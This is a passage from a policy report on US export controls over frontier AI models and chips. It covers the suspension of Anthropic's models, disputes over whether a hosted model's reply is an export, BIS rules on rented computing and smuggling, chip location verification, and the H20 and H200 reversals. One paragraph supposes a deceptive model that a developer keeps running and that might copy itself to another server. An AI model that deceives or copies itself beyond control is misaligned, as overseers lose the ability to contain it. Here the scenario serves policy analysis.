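- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to tell the government about any malicious activity

These are recognisably safety duties, and the second gives the government some influence over models that did not yet exist. Eighteen days of export control produced them, which is evidence that officials can use this law for something like safety. But Lutnick's summary contains no tests, deadlines or penalties, and the public cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its models or only promised to cooperate. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not publish what the approval required.

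### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

Users of Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but they never receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat something other than a shipment as the export, and lawyers have considered four possibilities.

| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
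| Use of the model from abroad | Customers in other countries | BIS has long advised that remote use of hosted software is not an export |
| Use of the model by a foreigner in the United States | Foreign staff, students and visitors | A deemed export needs a "release" of technology or source code |
| Particular answers | Foreigners who receive controlled technical information | The letter named no answers and no controlled items |

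Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so the dispute has centred on the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating an ordinary reply as a release stretches the term considerably. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and neither does having potential access. The person has to learn something about the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable to repair a program learns about the program but does not see Fable's weights, architecture or source code.

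BIS's own advice supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if they transfer no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the letter went out.

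The government can reply that a model differs from other hosted software because its answers may let others copy its abilities. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's skill, then giving access to the model slowly releases the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The analogy is good but not conclusive, because distillation at scale may be easier than rebuilding source code. A court would need evidence of how much skill an attacker could extract.

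Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which treats Fable's answers as the controlled technology and so avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, Anthropic has plainly released that information to the user. This argument would justify a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers from reaching users, which was the fact in dispute.

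The legal authorities the letter cites raise further problems. One was the rule on military-intelligence uses, which covers a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk involving foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. The government could answer that any foreign user might pass the results to China, but an American user could do the same.

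The other authority was the provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before using it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is easier to defend for a department letter based on the military-intelligence rule than for one based on section 4817, because that section's controls depend on officials having already identified the technologies through the interagency and public notice process.

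Urgency and judicial deference also help the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's account of both sides, Loveless (2026) sets out the view that officials who fear an irreversible transfer should stop it first and settle the technical argument afterwards. A judge who has no expertise in AI and is given a national security warning might well agree, at least for a few weeks.

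Sanctions law would not have solved the problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, a model's replies may qualify.

Judging by the published arguments, the order went further than even the best legal theory for it could support. A control on the weights, or on answers that help with cyberattacks, would have been easier to defend. But controlling the weights would not have affected customers, and controlling only those answers would have required some trust in Anthropic's filters.

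No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under ECRA, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. The government could also lift other short orders before a judge rules on them.

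### What the government did next

The government also influenced the release of a competing model without an export order. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June, the day of the partial release of Mythos, OpenAI launched it to a small group of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI said that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The Anthropic letter had shown two weeks earlier what officials might do to a company that refused, but nobody outside the government and OpenAI can say how much it influenced OpenAI's decision.

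BIS again relied on a broad view of its powers in the November 2026 rule on rented computing. It had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote use of controlled technology, apparently because it thought it needed that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The rule also gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters.

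The November rule has a sounder legal basis than the Anthropic letter in one respect. It mainly requires a licence to send chips to a data centre or change their use there, and chips are plainly items that someone can export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without overturning it. It leaves open whether a person who uses a hosted model has received an export.

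The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of that question by explicitly allowing BIS to control remote access by foreigners, so the argument over "release" would matter much less. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers did not think BIS already had this power, but that is weak evidence because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt. Even with the new power, BIS would need a reason to treat a particular model as a controlled item, and in November it removed the only list entry written for model weights. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will also have to be reintroduced.

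### The missing standard and the gap at home

The Anthropic order shows how quickly export law can work. The company had no public warning, and the models were off within hours. A safety agency that discovered a dangerous model might need to move as fast. But the secrecy made it hard to judge whether the danger was real, and other developers could not tell from the letter what Anthropic had done wrong or what they should change.

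Hoefer distinguishes two standards that officials might have been applying. An incremental-risk standard would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do something that other available models did not. A capability-based standard would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, however common. Anthropic's defence that other models could find the same flaws is strong under the first standard but almost irrelevant under the second. The incremental-risk standard requires officials to know what models around the world can currently do. The capability-based standard is easier to apply and avoids waiting until a dangerous ability has spread, but it could cover nearly every advanced model.

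The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new systems from the main American laboratories before release, but officials have not published which test results would lead to which restrictions. BIS could start, as Mayer Brown suggests, by setting out technical criteria in its control list's holding category for newly identified technologies. Companies would then know in advance what would trigger a licence requirement, and they could challenge a decision that ignored the criteria.

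Using the law without such criteria risks driving away foreign customers. James Lewis, a former US official writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the ban irrelevant to the real problem, insecure software, and said it gave foreign customers good reason to look for other suppliers. He pointed to open-weight models from China, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. Lewis also thinks officials overstated the danger from AI in general, a judgement many safety researchers would reject, but his point about customers doesn't depend on it. If they move to open models because American ones might suddenly become unavailable, an export order will reach fewer of the systems people use.

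ECRA's largest gap is that it does not restrict Americans' use of a model inside the United States. American users lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A company that could reliably check nationality could answer a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. ECRA would not have stopped Anthropic's American employees from using Mythos 5 internally or training its successor during those eighteen days. BIS could keep the hypothetical deceptive model from foreign customers and foreign staff, but the developer could lawfully keep running it in Texas, where it might still copy itself to another server.

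A law for that case would have to reach American developers directly. Rozenshtein notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for such a law days before the letter arrived. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model when outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The executive order that President Trump had issued ten days before the letter instead set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government and, according to the R Street Institute, ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models.

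## Enforcement: smuggled chips, rented computing and location checks

BIS can write a rule in weeks, but it has trouble finding out whether buyers abroad obey it. Restricted chips reach Chinese users in two main ways. In diversion, a company ships chips to a country where it may lawfully sell them, and someone then sends them to China without a licence. In rented computing, the chips stay abroad and a Chinese company uses them over a network. An inspector may discover diversion by counting the chips at a data centre, but has to find out who the customers are to discover a rental.

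### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median would fill seven clusters of 20,000 chips, each the size of a large AI supercomputer at the start of 2024, though smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

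In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. If each chip cost between $30,000 and $60,000, that is roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips in a quarter, or 67,000 to 133,000 over a year at the same pace. The annual range is close to the think tank's median but only weakly supports it, because the newspaper's figure is a minimum and comes from an unusual quarter in which Chinese buyers had just lost their best legal option.

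Court cases cover less of the trade but give more detail. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The case involved at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they and others had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand that allegedly delivered 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China.

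A New York case involved much larger sums. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. If the allegation is true, one network handled more than the Financial Times found in the whole quarter it examined, and the lower end of the think tank's range looks implausible.

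Singapore brought its own case in February 2025, charging three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Prosecutors relied on Singapore's fraud law because the country does not have to enforce another country's export controls. A government less willing to help could have chosen not to prosecute.

BIS has few people to investigate any of this. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, and its several hundred staff also handle controls on many other goods. The Center for a New American Security reported that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, but new officers need training and a foreign government's permission before they can inspect anything.

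BIS therefore relies on companies to police their own sales, under the threat of large fines. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking machines, $252 million, which is more than the bureau's budget for the year. In a settlement with the German company Bosch, the head of export enforcement blamed a lack of vigilance and pointed to the benefits of self-reporting. Fines like these give an established manufacturer good reason to check its customers, but they do much less to deter a small trading company that can close before investigators reach it.

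### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many customers had no need to risk smuggling because renting them abroad seemed to be legal.

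Chinese firms were renting computing abroad on a large scale by early 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed that much of it served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese firms. He also named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. These are his estimates, and the gigawatt figures include ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

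The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies evade the export controls. Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and, the newspaper reported, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Police in Singapore were also investigating the company. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said it complied with US export rules. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips.

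The suspicion remained a year later. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. That report is second-hand and doesn't prove anything about Megaspeed's conduct. Nvidia's defence addresses only part of the suspicion. If Nvidia's staff find every chip in its rack in Malaysia, Megaspeed has not diverted them, but customers in China could still be using them remotely. Until recently, Megaspeed could have rented chips to Chinese customers and plausibly argued that it was obeying the law.

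### The guidance of May 2026

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to an office in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, as one piece of its worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

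BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for advanced computing chips, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule's worldwide licence requirement only for buyers without a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country.

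The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to switch off chips they already had, and allowed them to continue servicing those chips "until further notice". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the intervening year. BIS presented the guidance as a clarification of existing law, so a company that had shipped chips during that year could face a penalty. In practice, it would be awkward to punish a company for misreading BIS's position, because BIS took twelve months to explain it.

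### What the November 2026 rule requires

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that obtain chips abroad, but it did not deal with those that rent them. BIS turned to rentals in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released in mid-November and put into force on 19 November. The rule creates two separate licence requirements:

| | Five-country licence | Data-centre licence |
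|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides a large volume of computing to Chinese companies |
| Does the use matter? | No | Yes |
| Who or what is exempt | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the exporter files monthly reports | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports it |
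| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Case by case |

In the data-centre column, "Chinese companies" means firms with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, such as Russia or Iran.

BIS chose the five countries because it thinks people there are unusually likely to pass chips on to prohibited users. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a worse status in the licensing system for governments that tolerate evasion. This pressures governments to do some of the inspecting that BIS cannot do. According to The Vanguard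 USA, Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

An American cloud company can bring chips into its own data centre in Malaysia without the five-country licence. But WilmerHale points out that the data-centre requirement has no exemption for American companies, so the company needs a licence if it rents enough of that computing to Chinese firms.

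"Enough" means chips whose total processing performance adds up to more than 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule of early 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. The new limit is also small compared with the needs of advanced AI. Even at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would take over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale of training at which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights.

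A data centre operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a rental among connected buildings. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as a single system, even when the link is only digital. Sites without such a link count separately, but it would be hard to train one large model across them.

BIS also covers indirect rental. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer with no Chinese parent that rents the chips and trains or supplies models for a user in China. Without this provision, a Chinese company could hire an intermediary to rent the chips. But data centre operators now have to know something about their customers' customers, which is much harder to establish than who owns the customer.

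The exclusion for recommender systems lets data centres continue to serve Chinese online shops and social media companies that use chips to rank products, posts or videos. It does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. BIS says it excluded recommenders because they do not pose the same security threat. But the same chips can run both kinds of system. An exporter has to report that the computing serves only a recommender, and BIS largely has to trust that report.

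Data centres that already provided a significant volume of computing to Chinese firms have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may face restrictions on future exports to them. BIS does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect it to include anything above the 12 million limit. The legal basis for requiring a licence is unclear, because these chips are already in place and nobody is exporting them. WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The legal basis is clearer for a data centre that starts serving Chinese firms later, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer inside the country, which needs permission just as a shipment does.

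BIS's position on past exports is more contentious. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now reads this phrase as having always covered a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing. Companies that read it differently are supposed to report themselves. BIS had long advised cloud companies otherwise. Its May 2025 policy statement, summarised by Mondaq, called training models for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. BIS would have had little reason to call this only a warning sign if many of the same rentals were already illegal. It may still persuade a court that its reading fits the rule's wording, but companies had good reason not to expect that reading.

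The rule also tightens the checks on foundries. A factory or packaging company now has fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data-centre chip if the designer comes from China, one of the five countries or certain other places on BIS's lists. Such designers generally need BIS's approval or authorisation instead. The change also affects some firms with no connection to China. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

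### How customer checks work

The law has long required exporters to investigate suspicious buyers. The November rule makes them investigate the buyer's customers as well. Suppose a server company wants to sell H200s to a data centre in Japan, which is outside the five countries. The company must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must also keep records of the answers and warn the data centre that it would need BIS's permission if it later switched to serving Chinese firms above the limit.

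An exporter takes a serious risk if it ships chips despite a refusal to answer. Holland & Knight says BIS will presume the exporter knew about the forbidden use, while National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead.

The checks work best when the customer is an established company with public accounts. Ownership can be hard to trace through several countries, and "control" can include influence that doesn't appear in any share register. Data centre operators also have a reason to accept a plausible answer, because further questions might lose them a customer. BIS can punish a careless company afterwards, but only if it learns about the rental.

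### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would give BIS evidence that doesn't depend on a buyer's paperwork. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce one.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
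3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the answer back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip answered.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

The random number matters because it prevents anyone from recording an old answer and replaying it. The conversion relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

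**Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to answer a server, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Hainan, the island off China's southern coast, could not answer a server in Singapore that quickly, because the two are roughly 1,900 kilometres apart.

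The chip is usually much closer than the calculation suggests, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. These factors can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A strict test would allow for signals travelling faster than in ordinary fibre, up to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres and still exclude Hainan.

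A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The delay might be due to smuggling or a congested network. Using more servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside the circle around each of them. Chips near a border are still hard to place. One that answers a server in Hanoi in two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it, but that area includes a strip of southern China.

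The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, since another device could then respond in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond, so officials would need a rule for how long a chip can go without responding before they investigate. Even when the check works perfectly, it doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing, so a chip in Malaysia that a company in Shenzhen rents around the clock would pass.

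### The Chip Security Act and China's objections

The November rule relies on records and customer checks. Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a technical requirement in May 2025, when he introduced the Chip Security Act. A bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before companies export them. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or been tampered with. The department would also study further security mechanisms with the Defense Department. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

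The short deadline would favour methods that work on existing chips through a software update, which makes sense if the aim is to slow smuggling soon. A well-funded buyer who physically has the chip can attack software in more ways than a purpose-built security circuit, but designing such a circuit into a new generation of chips takes years.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It would be available first for Blackwell chips, and customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data-centre owners to monitor the health of their equipment, but an honest operator could also use it to show a regulator where its chips are. Because smugglers would not install it, the software can't do much against diversion unless sellers or governments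 make it a condition of supply.

China objected to the idea before Nvidia's software became public. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and later argued that adding one would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

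Measuring a delay doesn't require being able to switch a chip off or read a customer's data, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust that an American company hadn't added those abilities too. Openly published software would help outsiders check this, though they couldn't inspect the chip's internal circuits in the same way. The objection is therefore reasonable even if Nvidia is telling the truth, and any American security agency would probably raise it about a Chinese chip.

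### What a safety regulator could use

The monthly reports under the November rule are the closest thing BIS has to a chip registry. An exporter that uses the exemption for American companies in the five countries must report the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. A safety regulator with access to those reports could add up the computing power each American company was accumulating there and calculate the minimum time it would need for a training run of a given size. With 10,000 H100s, for example, a company would need at least 117 days at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers to perform 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could use these estimates to decide which sites to ask about.

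To become a safety registry, the system would have to include purchases outside the five countries and chips inside the United States, where American companies train many of the most capable models. The reported fields identify products and quantities but not individual chips. A regulator would need serial numbers to match the records with the machines in a building, and updates whenever an owner sold, moved or scrapped a machine.

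Customer checks would help a safety regulator identify who was using large numbers of chips. If an unknown company rented thousands of them, the data centre would already have asked who owned it, and the exporter would have a record of the screening. But the checks sort customers by nationality and ownership, so an American developer with a reckless training plan would pass easily, while a careful Chinese hospital might need a licence. A safety regulator would have to ask every large customer how big its training run was, what tests the model had undergone and what would happen if it failed. Companies would also have to send their records to the regulator routinely instead of keeping them in their own files.

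In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office. The proposal would have given officials information about particular training runs, which the November 2026 rule does not, but like that rule it left out American customers.

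Location verification could let a safety regulator confirm that a declared cluster still exists and that its owner has not moved chips to a hidden site. It would work the same way in Texas as in Malaysia, if the law required it. The regulator would still need separate evidence of what the chips were doing, such as tamper-resistant logs of large training runs or inspections of the data centre. If China accepted the method under an agreement, both governments would also need to trust the servers that send the challenges and the companies that hold the keys.

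## Does the national security framing make the controls last?

Supporters of the dual-purpose claim expect chip controls to outlast any one government because several groups want them for different reasons. If one group loses an election or loses interest, the others can keep supporting the controls. China hawks want to hold back the Chinese armed forces. Human rights advocates want to deny the Chinese state computing power for surveillance, a purpose BIS gave for the controls in 2022. Some people who worry about AI risk want fewer companies competing to build the most powerful systems, or want tools that a safety regulator could inherit.

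The law also helps the controls last, because ECRA has no expiry date. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed several times, and presidents had to use emergency powers to keep the controls in force. BIS's staff and the compliance departments of large exporters stay in place when a new president takes office. Politicians also risk looking weak if they relax a rule on China, whereas they can present dropping a safety rule for American companies as help for innovation.

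Chip makers have a financial reason to push for looser controls. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, or about 8 per cent. Presidents can also offer access to chips in trade talks, especially when China is withholding minerals that American factories need. They can do so quickly because the exemption that lets BIS tighten a rule without public comment also lets it loosen one.

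### The H20 reversal

Under President Biden, BIS did not significantly loosen the chip controls on China. The October 2023 rule tightened the October 2022 controls and ended sales of the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rule. President Trump's administration at first went further. When it told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and orders.

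Three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. Observer credits Huang with helping to win the reversal. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked it to a trade deal covering Chinese rare earths. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The H20 was as useful for a Chinese supercomputer in August as in April, so the security assessment can hardly explain the change.

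The payment also gave the government a financial interest in the sales. ECRA forbids fees for processing licence applications, and lawyers questioned whether the arrangement was legal.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the government's share as 25 per cent of the revenue, while Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it a 25 per cent tariff. The two descriptions are compatible because the chips are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can collect its share as an import tariff.

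The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) policy took effect on 15 January 2026. An application qualifies for case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it has the same performance score, 15,832, which is nearly seven times the H20's. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X scores about 20,900. BIS apparently chose a chip it was willing to see exported and set the performance limit just above that chip's score.

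The exporter must certify that no military user will have access to the chips, including over a network. This requirement is in addition to the cap at half of US shipments, the laboratory tests and the customer checks.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips sent to China from a third country and for chips sent to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company was therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

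BIS also presented this loosening as a security measure. It claimed an exemption from a presidential order on cutting regulation because the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". BIS reasoned that the conditions would stop China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. Officials can defend that position, but a year earlier they had used the same kind of justification to refuse exports of these chips.

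Commerce then approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The records show approvals for 150,000 chips for the Chinese internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approved total is about six times the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

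None of the approved chips had shipped by May, however, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026), a short report on a Chinese technology news site, links the halt to China's import restrictions. If that is right, China did more than the United States to keep H200s out for much of 2026.

### What the pattern shows

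| When | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Security, human rights | None prominent |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds | Tighter | Security | Chips designed around the first rule |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter | Security | None prominent |
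| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Security, including misuse of AI | Change of president days away |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Security | None prominent |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Looser | Trade, diplomacy | Protests from industry and allies |
| July–August 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Looser | Trade, revenue | Nvidia's lobbying, Chinese minerals |
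| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Looser | Security in the rule; revenue in Trump's deal | Nvidia's lobbying |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent to Chinese firms | Tighter | Security | Scandal at Nvidia |

The government gave security as a reason for all six tightenings, but BIS also gave it for the largest loosening on chips for China. The security framing therefore helps explain why the government keeps regulating these chips, but does not predict whether the next rule will tighten or loosen the controls. AI safety, meaning keeping AI systems under human control, was not the stated reason for any of the nine changes, though the Diffusion Rule's concern with misuse came closest.

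All three loosenings came under Trump, between May 2025 and January 2026. Nine decisions by two administrations are too few to separate the effect of the framing from that of his personal approach to trade. But the fear of looking weak on China should have strongly restrained a Republican president, and it didn't stop him. The Business Times notes that most Republicans in Congress kept quiet about the H200 decision.

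The national security framing may have limited how far the controls were loosened. Nvidia also wanted to sell China chips from Blackwell, its newer generation, and the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. How far policy retreated depends on the measure. The H200 matches the H800 in raw arithmetic speed, and China could buy the H800 until October 2023, so by that measure the legal ceiling had returned to where it stood in Biden's first year of controls. But the H200 in 2026 was much further behind the best American chips than the H800 had been in 2023. The H200 decision is a serious loss for anyone who wants to limit China's total computing power, though someone who only wants to keep the United States a generation ahead might accept it.

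### The case for selling chips to China

Supporters of the loosening also argued that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Most AI developers write software with Nvidia's programming tools, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers can keep buying Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses the customers whose orders and complaints would help it improve. The United States also keeps some leverage because it can threaten to cut off supply. In July 2025, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

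Huang has made the same case for years. He profits from chip sales to China, but that doesn't make him wrong. He told House members on 1 December 2026 that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and set global standards, The Business Times reports. Others who favour selling add that legal sales pay for American research, and that smuggling cases prove only that chips get past the controls, not that stricter ones would work. In an interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, Huang called the restrictions a mistake that would be "hard to unwind". He also said that anyone who cares about AI safety worldwide must open dialogues.

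Hawks reply that the controls are working. They cite earlier testimony that the restrictions have slowed China's progress in AI chips, and argue that the US lead is worth protecting even if enforcement is imperfect. They add that a chip sold today can be used to train models immediately, while any benefit from China's dependence on US chips would come later and is uncertain.

The events of 2025 and 2026 also complicate the sellers' case, because dependence requires a willing buyer and the Chinese government has been discouraging purchases. It had good reason to, since Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. A supplier that might cut off sales at any time is a poor one to rely on, and each use of the threat gives Chinese companies more reason to look elsewhere. The sellers' argument would have been more persuasive if the United States had sold chips steadily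 from the start. It is also more persuasive for chips that China can nearly match than for Blackwell, which would give Chinese developers a capability they can't get at home.

### November 2026

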